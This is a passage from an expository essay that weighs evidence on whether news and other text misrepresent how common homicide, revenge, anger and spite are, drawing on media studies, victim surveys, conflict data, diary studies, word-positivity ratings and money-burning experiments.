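Lichtenstein and her colleagues thought newspaper coverage influenced people's beliefs about causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students they asked, and 23% of the members of a local women's civic group, knew that strokes killed more. People tended to overestimate deaths from tornadoes, floods and homicide and to underestimate deaths from diabetes, stroke and asthma. In the later work with Combs, people's estimates were strongly related to the number of deaths reported in the newspapers, even after controlling for how common each cause was, with partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers. Slovic and colleagues warned that people's views could also influence coverage, with newspapers printing what people already thought important.

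Lichtenstein and colleagues warned one group that publicity and vivid memories could distort their answers, and asked them to guard against this. The group did no better than people who had not been warned.

For decades textbooks repeated that news coverage distorts people's estimates of risk, but almost all the evidence came from this one study, which included no statistical test of whether dramatic causes differed from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysing the American data along with data from a German and a Swiss study of nearly the same causes. For each study he ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes ranked higher in coverage and estimates than in actual deaths.

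Dramatic causes of death received more coverage in all three countries, although the German evidence was weak on one of the two measures of drama. People gave these causes higher estimates only in the American data. Taken together, the three studies' results were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect on people's estimates as if it had one. In every study, the number of people participants personally knew who had died of each cause predicted their estimates. People seem to give more weight to the deaths of people they knew, such as relatives who died of heart disease, than to the many murders they read about.

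Pachur's result is a good reason to stop treating the old claim as settled, but it doesn't prove the opposite. The three studies had 204 participants in all. Rankings also hide some errors, since a person could overestimate homicides threefold and still rank them correctly. Pachur then added eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured coverage. In the paper, the combined evidence still favoured no effect but was too weak to decide the matter, although the Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes the added estimates as further confirmation.

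Some of the apparent effect of the news may come from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this tendency for both dramatic and undramatic causes, and *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports a similar pattern in Britain. Homicide is rare compared with heart disease, so people would probably overestimate it to some extent even if they never saw a newspaper.

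Worrying about crime is also different from estimating deaths. Our World in Data cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. This doesn't show that the news caused the worry, since people who are already worried may seek out crime news. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that there was more crime than the year before, even though crime fell a great deal over that period.

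Pachur thinks that people discount the news because they know it is a poor sample, and use what has happened around them instead. Someone who had only newspapers to rely on would have nothing to check them against.

### Homicide, accidents and motive

Homicide and terrorism are the only causes on Ritchie's list that involve deliberately harming someone else, and both are heavily over-reported. But the counts from the 1970s suggest that newspapers favor drama at least as much as malice. Tornadoes had over seven times as many articles per death as homicide, although the tornado rate is based on just 21 articles. Accidents as a whole had about 50 times as many articles per death as heart disease, and homicide had about six times as many as accidents. Most of the gap between homicide and heart disease therefore also exists between accidents and heart disease, and intention can't explain that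 part.

Even the sixfold difference comes partly from counting articles instead of deaths. The two papers ran 528 articles on 486 homicide deaths, but only 551 on 1,311 accidental deaths. Accidents often kill several people at once, and a murder can produce further articles when the police make an arrest and when the case comes to trial. Counting the deaths reported reduces homicide's lead over accidents from about sixfold to about twofold.

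In the *New York Times* in 2023, the gap in coverage per death between homicide and accidents was much larger. Accidents received 9.7% of the coverage and caused 7.8% of the deaths, while homicide received about 35 times as much coverage per death as accidents did. Acisu's search terms explain part of this gap, because the homicide terms covered all sorts of violence, while the accident terms left out falls, even though the death count included them. A national newspaper may also be less likely to report a local drowning than the Eugene paper was. Deliberate killing probably does attract extra coverage, but these studies don't show whether the true multiple is closer to two or 35.

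None of the counts separates killings by motive. The official category behind the homicide figures is called "Assault", and its codes record how the victim died, such as by a gun or a knife, but not why. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper, a drunk who hits a stranger too hard and a woman who poisons the man who ruined her family each add one to the total, though only the woman clearly killed for revenge.

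Newspapers often report a motive, but only for the killings they cover. *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide* (Sorenson, Manz and Berk, 1998) compared 2,782 homicide stories in the *Los Angeles Times* with the 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County from 1990 to 1994. That is about one story for every three or four killings, close to Isch's rate, and since some killings get many stories, most of the others must get none. Taylor notes in *The nature of newspaper coverage of homicide* that earlier research found newspapers were more likely to cover killings by strangers. People usually take revenge on someone they know, so newspapers could greatly exaggerate how common homicide is and still under-report revenge killings compared with other homicides. Revenge that doesn't kill anyone often goes unreported even to the police, and it doesn't appear in the death register.

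## Revenge in a national survey, and harm that is never written down

Researchers can learn about revenge that never reached the police or the newspapers by asking people whether they have taken any. Maartje Elshout and her colleagues did this in the Netherlands, using a panel that represents the Dutch population and answers internet surveys every month. Of the two papers based on the answers, *Situational Precursors of Revenge* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, 2017) examines what turns a wish for revenge into an act, and *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, 2019) describes the acts themselves.

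The team told panel members a month in advance that the questionnaire would be about feelings of revenge, because it worried that people might otherwise say too quickly that they had never had any. Of the 1,767 participants, 33.9% still said they had never felt vengeful. But 440 said they had taken revenge at least once in their lives, which is about a quarter of all participants and 38% of those who had ever felt vengeful.

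A quarter is the share of people who took revenge, so it counts a man who did it once at school the same as a man who does it every month. The participants were 52 years old on average, so they had lived about 91,000 years between them. If each of the 440 took revenge only once, the rate would be roughly five acts per 1,000 people per year. That is the lowest rate that fits the answers, and the true rate could be many times higher.

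### What the avengers did

The researchers asked 225 of the 440 to describe an occasion when they had taken revenge on one person, and received 139 usable accounts. Some people had retaliated in several ways, so the accounts contained 172 acts that the researchers could classify. They used the same method to classify the offences that had provoked the revenge.

| Type of act | Share of provoking offences | Share of acts of revenge |
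|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or rejecting someone, or ending contact | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Reporting someone to an authority, such as a boss or a court | (revenge only) | 13.4% |
| Damaging someone's reputation, for instance by gossip | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Physical or sexual violence | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Arguing, yelling or name-calling | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Annoying someone, for instance with loud music | 18.4% | 12.2% |
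| Belittling, bullying or humiliating someone | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Sabotage, such as trying to get someone fired | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Damaging or stealing property | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Lying, infidelity or breaking a promise | 13.8% | 0% |

Seven in eight acts of revenge involved no violence, and the most common kind was shutting the other person out. Revenge was still violent nearly twice as often as the offences that provoked it, but this comparison is based on only 22 violent acts of revenge and 12 violent offences.

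Most avengers knew the person who had wronged them. Co-workers (17.3%) and friends (14.4%) were the largest groups, and only 7.2% were strangers. Elshout and colleagues compared the avengers' accounts with those of people describing a time when they had wanted revenge but had not taken it, and found that the avengers' grievances were no more severe. The avengers reported more opportunity to respond on the spot, averaging 3.69 on a seven-point scale against 2.96 for the others. They were also more likely to have been excluded or rejected, which accounted for 14.4% of their grievances (only 25 incidents) and 7.2% of the others'.

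Only 14.4% of those who took revenge did so within a minute, while 64.7% waited at least a day and 48.2% at least a week. Of the 90 people who described a single offence and a single act of revenge, only 25 responded with the same type of act as the offence.

Elshout and colleagues argue that such revenge is often poorly suited to deterrence, because the offender may not connect a snub in March with an insult in February. In most laboratory games, by contrast, players punish one another with immediate monetary penalties. The delay is a problem for McCullough and his co-authors' theory that revenge evolved to deter exploitation, but it doesn't refute the theory, because an avenger can tell the offender what the snub was for.

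### Problems with the survey

The survey may understate how many people take revenge. The Dutch word for revenge, *wraak*, has a negative connotation, and Dutch has no good milder substitute. *Straffen*, to punish, usually refers to parents and children, and *terugpakken*, to get back at someone, suggests a prank. Some participants may have been unwilling to admit to *wraak*, and others may never have thought of what they did as revenge. The questionnaire also ended early, with full payment, for anyone who said they had never felt vengeful. Participants didn't know this beforehand, but some may have guessed. Elshout and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that most Dutch people never take revenge.

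The percentages for different types of revenge are also less reliable because 86 of the 225 people gave no usable account. Some left the question blank, wrote only that they had taken revenge, or said the act was too private to describe. Others described an occasion when they had not taken revenge. If people are more willing to write about ignoring a friend than about beating one up, violence made up more than 12.8% of the acts. The figure for reporting to an authority could be too high, since someone who presses charges may want justice or protection as well as revenge.

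The accounts also reflect the avengers' point of view. On a seven-point scale, avengers gave the offences against them an average severity of 5.86 and their own revenge only 2.80. Three independent raters who read the same accounts scored the offences and the revenge almost equally, at 3.26 and 3.32. The raters may still have underestimated the revenge relative to the offences, because they had only the avengers' descriptions to judge from.

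Elshout and colleagues also say that revenge is about as common in life as punishment is in laboratory games, but they compare whether people have ever taken revenge with whether people punish someone in a single game.

### People who remember being the target

Before the main study, Elshout and colleagues asked 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, an American website where people do small paid tasks, whether they could recall a specific time when someone had taken revenge on them. Of these, 152 (76%) could. They remembered feeling almost as surprised as angry.

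The samples differ too much to compare this figure with the Dutch quarter and conclude that two thirds of people who take revenge keep quiet about it. The online workers were 32 years old on average, 20 years younger than the Dutch participants, and were not selected to represent a country. They also answered in English, which has milder ways of talking about revenge.

The two figures could differ even within a single population. If 25 people in a village of 100 each took revenge on three different neighbours, and no neighbour suffered it twice, a survey that everyone answered truthfully would count 25 people who had taken revenge and 75 who had been targets.

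Targets also have to guess at a motive that avengers know. A woman whose colleague reports her to their manager may see revenge where the colleague saw a duty, so some of the 152 may have been wrong about the motive. Some people may also have suffered revenge without recognising it. The contrast suggests that how much revenge researchers find depends a great deal on whether they ask avengers or targets. In written accounts, the amount should likewise depend on which of them is writing.

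### From the survey to the written record

To measure how much text distorts revenge, a researcher could sort the acts of revenge in newspapers, novels or forum posts into the Dutch survey's categories and compare the percentages. If half the acts in a newspaper were violent, compared with 12.8% in the survey, violence would be over-represented by a factor of about four (50 ÷ 12.8). The survey provides only the 12.8% figure, so the percentage in text would have to be counted separately.

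Many of the acts in the survey would be as hard to find in text as an office snub, and the delay makes some of them even harder to find. If a man stops answering an old friend's calls weeks after a quarrel over money, even a mutual friend may not see the connection. Complaints to a boss or a court leave documents, but these describe the misconduct rather than the wish for revenge. Some acts of revenge are themselves text. If a dismissed waiter posts a false review of the restaurant, it may end up in a training corpus, where it will look like an opinion about the food.

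Academic writing also favours dramatic cases. *Situational Precursors of Revenge* opens with rape, murder, school shootings, mass murder and the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Its participants' most common grievance was that somebody had annoyed them. The severe cases are a good reason to study revenge, but someone who read only the opening would get a poor idea of the data.

### Violence the police never hear about

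Surveys of crime victims show that serious harm goes unrecorded too. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks people aged 12 and over what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the police heard about almost half of violent incidents in 2024, but the share varied greatly by type. The table combines those shares with incident counts from *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026).

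| Crime | Incidents in 2024 | Share the police heard about | Implied number the police did not hear about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 626,000 | 73% | 169,000 |
| Aggravated assault | 1,297,000 | 69% | 402,000 |
| Simple assault | 5,373,000 | 40% | 3,224,000 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 911,000 | 24% | 692,000 |

The last column is approximate because the incident counts come from a redesigned version of the questionnaire and the shares don't. The counts also include attempts and threats.

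The idea that people keep quiet about lesser harms fits simple assault, which involves no weapon and no serious injury, but not rape. Rape is among the gravest crimes in the survey, yet the police heard about a smaller share of rapes and sexual assaults than of any other type of violence. Victims told interviewers about seven robberies for every ten rapes and sexual assaults, but by these figures the police heard about roughly 21 robberies for every ten rapes and sexual assaults. A newspaper that covered every case the police knew of, and no others, would make robbery look about twice as common as sexual violence.

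The survey's rates of reporting to the police don't show how often violence is described in text that others can read. Most incidents reported to the police never become news, and a woman who never tells the police that her husband beats her may describe it years later in a memoir or on an anonymous forum. The survey does show that millions of violent acts a year are not reported to the police, which closes one common route into text, and that one of the worst kinds is reported least often.

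The survey misses some crimes too, because some victims won't tell an interviewer about them, especially if the person who hurt them is in the next room. It also leaves out homicide, the violent crime newspapers cover most heavily, because it relies on interviews with victims.

### Attacks in Afghanistan that did not make the news

Killings are hard to hide in a peaceful country with a death register, but in a war even deadly attacks can go unreported. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared international news reports about Afghanistan with military forces' internal records, which contain almost all insurgent attacks. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024), Weidmann found that international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in 2008.

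Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be in the news than attacks elsewhere, presumably because somebody could call a journalist. Weidmann explains that this can mislead anyone who uses news reports to study the causes of violence. Mobile phones seemed to increase insurgent violence in the news data, but the effect disappeared in the military data, so the phones had increased the reports and not the attacks.

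Weidmann then re-examined an earlier study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach that had linked mobile phones to violence in Africa. He had no military records to check it against, so he compared attacks by how many people they killed. He reasoned that an attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phones. If phones only increased reporting, their apparent effect should shrink as attacks become deadlier, and it did. Pierskalla and Hollenbach disagreed with him about how much this proves. In *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, they found no strong evidence that their result was wholly due to reporting bias, which leaves open the possibility that part of it was.

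The military records are not a perfect standard. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, compared a version published by WikiLeaks with ACLED, a dataset of conflict events taken from media reports. For 2008 and 2009, the military log had 3,559 deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces, and ACLED had 2,568. The two sources often recorded different clashes, so these totals do not show that the media caught 72% of those in the log. Their correlation was 0.68 when Weidmann compared whole provinces month by month, but only 0.29 for districts week by week. More than half of the district-weeks with deadly fighting in the log had none in ACLED, and most of those with fighting in ACLED had none in the log. Wrong dates and places in news reports may explain some of the mismatch, and the military probably missed some clashes too.

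Weidmann had to discard the vast majority of the log's more than 70,000 entries to get down to 3,559 clashes. Many of those he discarded were incidents in which nobody died, which troops recorded but the international news never reported. Shaver (2022), in *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, compared news-based data with official records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria, and also found that the news-based data under-reported non-deadly violence.

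The distortion in the news came mainly from which attacks were reported, and the reports did not seem to exaggerate the attacks they covered. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann describes matching 1,077 deadly clashes in news reports with the military records of the same clashes. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half the cases. In the rest, the news figure was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

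Vesco and colleagues surveyed staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, who compile deaths in war from news and other reports, about how complete the death counts are for recorded events. The answers imply that the staff expect about two deaths on average where the records show one, and about 130 where the records show 100. These are expert judgements, not body counts, but they fit the pattern in Afghanistan, where smaller events are more likely to go unrecorded.

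### Deaths that stop being news

Journalists who have covered wars describe a similar filter. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues interviewed several for *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023). One said an attack is much less likely to get a story if nobody dies. But another said attacks on security forces in Burkina Faso no longer make international headlines, even when they kill six or ten people, because they happen so regularly. A third said the deaths of ten Iraqis would not have been worth a story in the *New York Times* during the Iraq War.

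Gordon and Van Durme's hypotheses about expectation and value can explain these remarks. They also suggest limits to Weidmann's assumption that very deadly attacks always get reported. A news agency may run a few lines about 20 deaths in a place where readers are used to such news, and perhaps nobody will write anything more.

Journalists sometimes photograph or film an event without writing about it. Shaver and colleagues followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month in 2023 and found 65 protests and similar events. For 25 of them, the agency planned photographs or video but no article. This example is about protests rather than cruelty, but it shows that an event can be well documented and still be missing from text.

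Powerful people can also keep cruelty out of the news. Baum and Zhukov's study of the Libyan revolution, as described by Vesco and colleagues, found that media in non-democracies ignored atrocities by governments and over-reported those by rebels. Media in democracies showed the opposite pattern. Someone who read newspapers from only one of these groups would therefore misjudge who was cruel.

### Is cruelty over-represented in text?

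Like the homicide counts, the figures on crime and war don't separate violence by motive, so we can't use them to calculate a reporting rate for cruelty. But they do show that we can't safely assume text exaggerates cruelty just because it exaggerates murder, since cruelty includes both notorious acts and acts that almost nobody hears about.

Suppose the people of a city carry out 1,000 cruel acts and 9,000 kind ones in a year, so 10% of the acts are cruel. Ten of the cruel acts are notorious, and the local press mentions each of them 30 times. The other 990 happen in private and get ten mentions in total. The kind acts get 900 mentions. Cruelty then accounts for 310 of 1,210 mentions, or 26%, which is about 2.6 times its actual share.

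Now suppose that the press mentions each of the ten notorious acts only five times and everything else stays the same. Cruelty then accounts for 60 of 960 mentions, or 6%, and is under-represented. The bias has changed direction because the press covered ten cases less, not because anyone behaved differently.

In both versions, the city's newspapers give a wrong picture of what cruelty is like. Notorious acts make up 1% of the cruelty in the city, but 97% of the mentions of cruelty in the first version and 83% in the second. A reader could therefore overestimate or underestimate how common cruelty is, and in either case would know almost nothing about the kind that most victims suffer.

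## Everyday anger and the surplus of positive words

Newspapers overrepresent homicide, and web pages mention murder more often than breathing, but these examples don't by themselves show that text makes life in general look nastier than it is. Testing that requires knowing how nasty ordinary life is, including on days when nothing happens that anyone would write about. Researchers have studied this by signalling people at random moments to ask what they feel, or by phoning them every evening to ask about their day.

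### How often people are angry

The first method is experience sampling. In *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, Mill, Kööts-Ausmees and colleagues (2018) signalled 110 Estonians seven times a day for two weeks. Each time, participants rated how much they felt each of nine emotions, from "not at all" to "to a large extent". They reported at least some anger on 6.19% of occasions, irritation on 25.95% and happiness on 67.95%.

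Most of the anger was mild. Of 660 reports of anger, 475 were of slight anger. Only 47 were of strong anger, or about one for every 230 signals.

These percentages are probably a little low. The 660 reports of anger are 6.19% of all 10,667 signals, but participants answered only 82.8% of the signals. Dividing by the answered signals gives about 7.5% for anger and 82% for happiness. Happiness is 11 times as common as anger either way. In an earlier study that Mill and colleagues cite, Trampe and colleagues found a rate of about 10% for anger.

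Half of the Estonians were students and the other half were over 60, so the sample left out the ages at which people are most likely to have jobs and young children. The signals also stopped at 8 p.m., and people may well ignore a signal during a shouting match.

Anger is also a poor measure of malice. Participants said they had held their anger in, at least partly, on 86% of the occasions when they felt it and had expressed it on 60%, so they often did both. They were also happy to some extent on 46% of the occasions when they felt angry. None of the nine emotions was a wish to hurt somebody.

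### Arguments, and arguments people let pass

Interviewers for the National Study of Daily Experiences phoned American adults on eight consecutive evenings. They asked whether the person had argued or disagreed with anyone since the day before, and whether they had let pass anything they could have argued about. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Charles, Piazza and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for 1,031 people in 1996 and 1997. *Resolution Status and Age as Moderators for Interpersonal Everyday Stress* (Witzel and Stawski, 2021) covers a second wave of 2,022 people several years later. The table also includes a diary study of Canadian teenagers.

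| Event | Who reported it | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Argument or disagreement | US adults, first wave | 9.3% |
| Argument or disagreement | US adults, second wave | 9.1% |
| Argument deliberately avoided | US adults, first wave | 14.4% |
| Argument deliberately avoided | US adults, second wave | 14.6% |
| Disagreement with a dating partner | Teenagers in Montreal | 21% |
| Physical violence against a dating partner | Teenagers in Montreal | 0.8% |

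American adults let about three arguments pass for every two they had. Most of the arguments they let pass probably never appear in text, and the interviewers learned about them only because they asked.

In the first wave, two thirds of the arguments were with spouses, partners or other relatives. In the second wave, people said that by the evening they had resolved nearly two thirds of both the arguments and the avoided arguments, excluding those they had not found stressful at all. Over the eight days, 36% of participants had at least one day with an argument and 27% reported no tension of either kind, according to Birditt, Nevitt and Almeida (2015), in *Daily interpersonal coping strategies*.

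A count of arguments doesn't show how people behaved in them. For *Age Differences in Exposure and Reactions to Interpersonal Tensions* (Birditt, Fingerman and Almeida, 2005), assistants classified 1,618 descriptions of arguments and avoided arguments from the first wave. In 27% of them the participant ignored the problem or let it pass, and in 20% they discussed it or made suggestions. They yelled, insulted someone or cursed in 4%, and the share with physical violence rounded to zero. Participants therefore described verbal abuse on roughly one day in a hundred, across some 7,200 interviews.

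That rate is probably too low. About a third of the descriptions were too vague to classify further, and the participants were describing their own conduct. Like the Dutch avengers, they may have made it sound milder than it was. They also tended to rate their troubles as more severe than outside coders did. Across all kinds of daily stress, their ratings averaged 2.7 on a four-point scale, compared with the coders' 1.8 for the same events (Almeida, 2005, *Resilience and Vulnerability to Daily Stressors Assessed via Diary Methods*).

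Eight days is a short period, but the days seem to have been fairly typical. *Independent trajectories of cognitive function and daily events across 9 years* reports that about two thirds of participants in the second wave said the week had been as stressful as usual, with the rest split evenly between more and less stressful. In *Daily exposure to stressors, daily perceived severity of stress, and mortality risk*, Glei and Weinstein (2024) found that the total number of daily stressors was about one every two days in all three waves, the last of which ended in 2019.

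Fortin, Paradis and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Perceptions and Conflict Behaviors during Disagreements*, followed 216 dating teenagers for two weeks. On average, the teenagers disagreed with their partner on 2.73 days. The 260 couples in *A dyadic daily diary investigation of partner-schema structures on relational well-being* reported fewer conflicts, an average of 2.05 over two weeks. The teenagers used problem-solving, such as looking for a balance between the two positions, in 97.1% of their disagreements.

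That figure makes the disagreements sound more peaceful than they were, because the same teenagers also withdrew in 58.1% of them, for instance by tuning the other person out, and used hostile tactics such as personal attacks in 34.1%. The three percentages add up to far more than 100%, so in many disagreements the teenagers both sought compromise and used hostile tactics. Eighteen teenagers reported pushing, hitting or otherwise physically attacking their partner, on 22 days in all. That is about 5% of the 434 days when the couple had disagreed in person, the only days on which the researchers asked about violence.

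### Common words are mostly pleasant

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, found that the most common words in text tend to be pleasant, which suggests that text does not make life look nasty in every respect. They assembled 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, web pages, tweets, film subtitles, song lyrics and the *New York Times*. They took 5,000 to 10,000 of the most frequent words from each and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). Each word got 50 ratings, about five million in all.

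In every collection, the median word scored above 5. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues had already found this for English in *Positivity of the English language* (2012).

The surplus is consistent but modest. The trend lines that Dodds and colleagues fitted to their data imply an average of about 6.0 for Spanish web pages, the most positive collection, 5.5 for the *New York Times* and 5.2 for Chinese books, the least positive. Raters don't seem to have simply preferred the upper half of the scale, since they gave "the" 4.98, almost exactly neutral. Speakers of different languages also largely agreed in their ratings of words with the same meaning, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89.

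The idea goes back to 1969, when Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, named after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. They collected evidence from small studies in several cultures that people use positive words more often and in more varied ways than negative ones, and learn them more easily. Later studies of word lists gave conflicting results, and some found more negative words than positive ones. But Dodds and colleagues note that the positive surplus tends to return once researchers account for how often people use each word.

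### More good events, more kinds of bad ones

Paul Rozin and his colleagues, and later Christian Unkelbach and his colleagues, have offered an explanation that would fit both results. They argue that good events are more common but bad events are more varied. Healthy weeks are much alike, for example, but there are hundreds of illnesses, each with a name. People therefore use a fairly small number of positive words very often and a large number of negative words rarely. A dictionary could then contain more words for wronging people than for treating them well, even in a country where people mostly treat each other well.

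The Estonian study illustrates both halves of this. Mill and her colleagues asked about seven unpleasant emotions, one pleasant one and surprise, and the pleasant one was far more common than any of the others. They chose the emotions themselves, so the study doesn't test either half.

The variety of bad events also makes hostility harder than kindness to find by searching for particular words, as with the office snub.

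Politeness could produce the same surplus. After a dull dinner, a guest might write to thank the host for a lovely evening. If people often choose pleasant words to please their readers, positive words will outnumber negative ones by more than good events outnumber bad ones. But people also tend to leave out what everyone expects, which reduces the number of positive words because most pleasant encounters are unremarkable. Nobody can tell from the ratings how far these two effects cancel out.

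For this reason, Dodds and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the positive bias points towards a positive social evolution and may be linked to a long decline in violence. A violent society with elaborate courtesies could have an equally positive vocabulary, and they did not compare their ratings with any measure of violence.

### Objections to rating words one at a time

The raters saw each word alone, not in a sentence, so "happy" gets the same score in "she was not happy" as in "she was happy". A blackmailer who writes "you have a lovely family" uses only neutral and pleasant words. Words with several meanings also cause problems. English-speaking raters took "lying" to mean telling falsehoods, but a translation program translated it as the Spanish word for lying down.

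Dodds and colleagues accept that individual words can mislead, but argue that such errors matter little in a long text, where many different words contribute to the average. When they traced the mood of *Moby Dick*, they left out "cried", which in the novel usually means "shouted", and "Coffin", which is a surname on Nantucket. Such changes made no noticeable difference to the curve. This is a good defence against random errors, but not if writers systematically use pleasant words for unpleasant purposes, as in sarcasm, threats and official euphemisms.

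A second objection is that the main result gives every word on the list the same weight. "The" counts as much as a word that people use thousands of times less often. If people used the negative words much more than the positive ones, text might not be mostly positive even though most words on the list are.

Dodds and colleagues answer that positivity hardly depends on frequency, and describe the typical decline as about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. Their own table suggests a somewhat stronger trend. Rarer words were less positive in 23 of the 24 collections, and the median decline was about 0.25 points per 10,000 places. In Korean film subtitles, the decline was nearly a full point.

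David Garcia and his colleagues challenged the claim in a comment published in 2015, arguing that the relationship between frequency and positivity differs from one language to another. Dodds and his co-authors replied that the critics had analysed a different and unsuitable set of data, and that measurement errors could not explain the positive surplus. The dispute matters more for whether there is a universal law of language than for whether common words lean positive, because the trend in the table is for more common words to be slightly more positive. If that trend holds, giving common words more weight won't turn the surplus into a deficit, although words like "the" will pull the average towards neutral.

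The most serious problem for a study of hostility is that the scale runs from sad to happy. "Funeral" and "revenge" would presumably both score low, but only revenge involves wanting to hurt someone. A memoir of bereavement could therefore get a lower score than a gloating account of how someone ruined a rival.

### Pleasant words and too many murders

The *New York Times* greatly over-reports homicide and is also one of the 24 collections with a positive vocabulary. The archive that Dodds and his co-authors used came out in 2008 and the count of homicide articles is from 2023, but newspapers were over-reporting homicide long before 2008. The newspaper's common words were more positive than those of English-language tweets or song lyrics, and it ranked seventh of the 24 by median score.

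Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose that a newspaper's words average 5.5, and that in a 1,000-word article about a murder, 30 words such as "killed" and "blood" score 2 while the rest average 5.5 as usual. The article's average is then

(970 × 5.5 + 30 × 2) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 5.4

which is still well above neutral. To bring the average down to 5, about one word in seven would have to score 2. An editor could fill the whole paper with murder stories like this one, and the average word would still be pleasant.

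Researchers can make the measure more sensitive by averaging only the strongly positive and strongly negative words. In their analysis of novels, Dodds and colleagues ignored every word that scored between 3 and 7. The last tenth of *Moby Dick* then came out much darker than the first quarter, mainly because words such as "missing", "shot" and "die" became more common. Tone can therefore show that a text has turned grim, but it can't show how many people died in the text or in the world.

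A positive vocabulary also doesn't rule out that text makes life look nastier than it is. If 5% of the encounters in a village are hostile, but 30% of those described in its newsletter are, the newsletter exaggerates hostility sixfold even though 70% of the encounters it describes are friendly. Whether text makes life look worse depends on how it compares with life, but the word ratings compare it only with the neutral point on a scale.

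The right comparison for anger is between how often people in a body of text are angry or happy and how often the same sort of people report feeling that way. The Estonian figures provide the self-reports for one small group. Dodds and his co-authors rated words but did not count the feelings or acts that people were describing. So the suspicion is well supported for homicide, but the evidence on everyday anger doesn't settle it.

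Some hostility would escape all of these methods. Suppose a woman's sister insults her cooking at a family dinner, and she says nothing. If a random signal prompted her that evening, she might report slight irritation, and an interviewer would record an argument that she let pass. Three weeks later, when the diary study is over, she deliberately doesn't pass on an invitation to a cousin's wedding. Afterwards she writes to her sister, "So sorry you missed it, it was a beautiful day!" The message would raise the average happiness of any collection of text that included it.

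## How many people pay to destroy another person's money

Surveys and diaries depend on people admitting that they wanted to hurt someone. In a laboratory, experimenters can give people a chance to harm a stranger for no gain and record who takes it. They also know how many people declined, whereas nobody has that count for everyday acts such as snubs at the office. These experiments give the clearest base rates of spite, although the rates vary widely with the design.

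### Burning money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) introduced the money-burning game, in which people pay to destroy other people's money. Four players sat behind screens and won money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received extra money, and everyone knew this. They began the final stage with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy some of the others' money. Destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on the session, and nobody received the destroyed money.

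In the experiment, 62.5% of players burned some of the others' money, although a player who cared only about money would have burned none. Burning by others destroyed 48.7% of the average player's earnings. Misunderstanding explains little of this. Even in sessions where the experimenters emphasized aloud that burning brought no gain, 58% of the players who had understood the game burned money.

Some of this burning was probably a protest against unfairness. Most players burned the richest of the others at least as heavily as the second richest, and the disadvantaged players considered whether someone had won the money or received it as a gift. The game shows that many people will pay to make others poorer, but not whether they do it out of spite or to undo an unearned advantage.

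The players may also have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs. *Fear the evil eye* describes a version in which the experimenter carried out only one randomly chosen player's decision. If a player's decision counted, nobody else's did, so there was nothing to retaliate against. Almost half the players still burned money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings.

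### Equal money and a place to hide

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove fairness as a motive by pairing students who could expect to earn the same amount. The 40 students, at Tilburg University, earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost.

In the open version, the victim could see exactly how much the partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount of up to €1.60, so the victim usually couldn't tell how much of the loss the partner had caused. The students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Students who earned less in a round did not destroy noticeably more, which counts against envy as the explanation.

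These percentages count decisions, and each student made eight or ten with the same partner, so a few students who destroyed money every time could account for much of the total. Repeated rounds also let victims take revenge. Destruction rose sharply in the final round of both versions, when victims could no longer respond, so fear of retaliation had probably deterred some students earlier.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) reduced the game to a single decision. Two players receive the same amount of money, and each decides at the same time whether to pay to reduce the other's. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022) used a version where each player starts with 100 units and can pay 10 to destroy 50 of the other's. The table shows the payoffs in this version.

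| | Player B leaves the money alone | Player B destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Player A leaves the money alone | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 50, B gets 90 |
| Player A destroys | A gets 90, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 10 units poorer by destroying. A can't teach B a lesson either, because they never play again.

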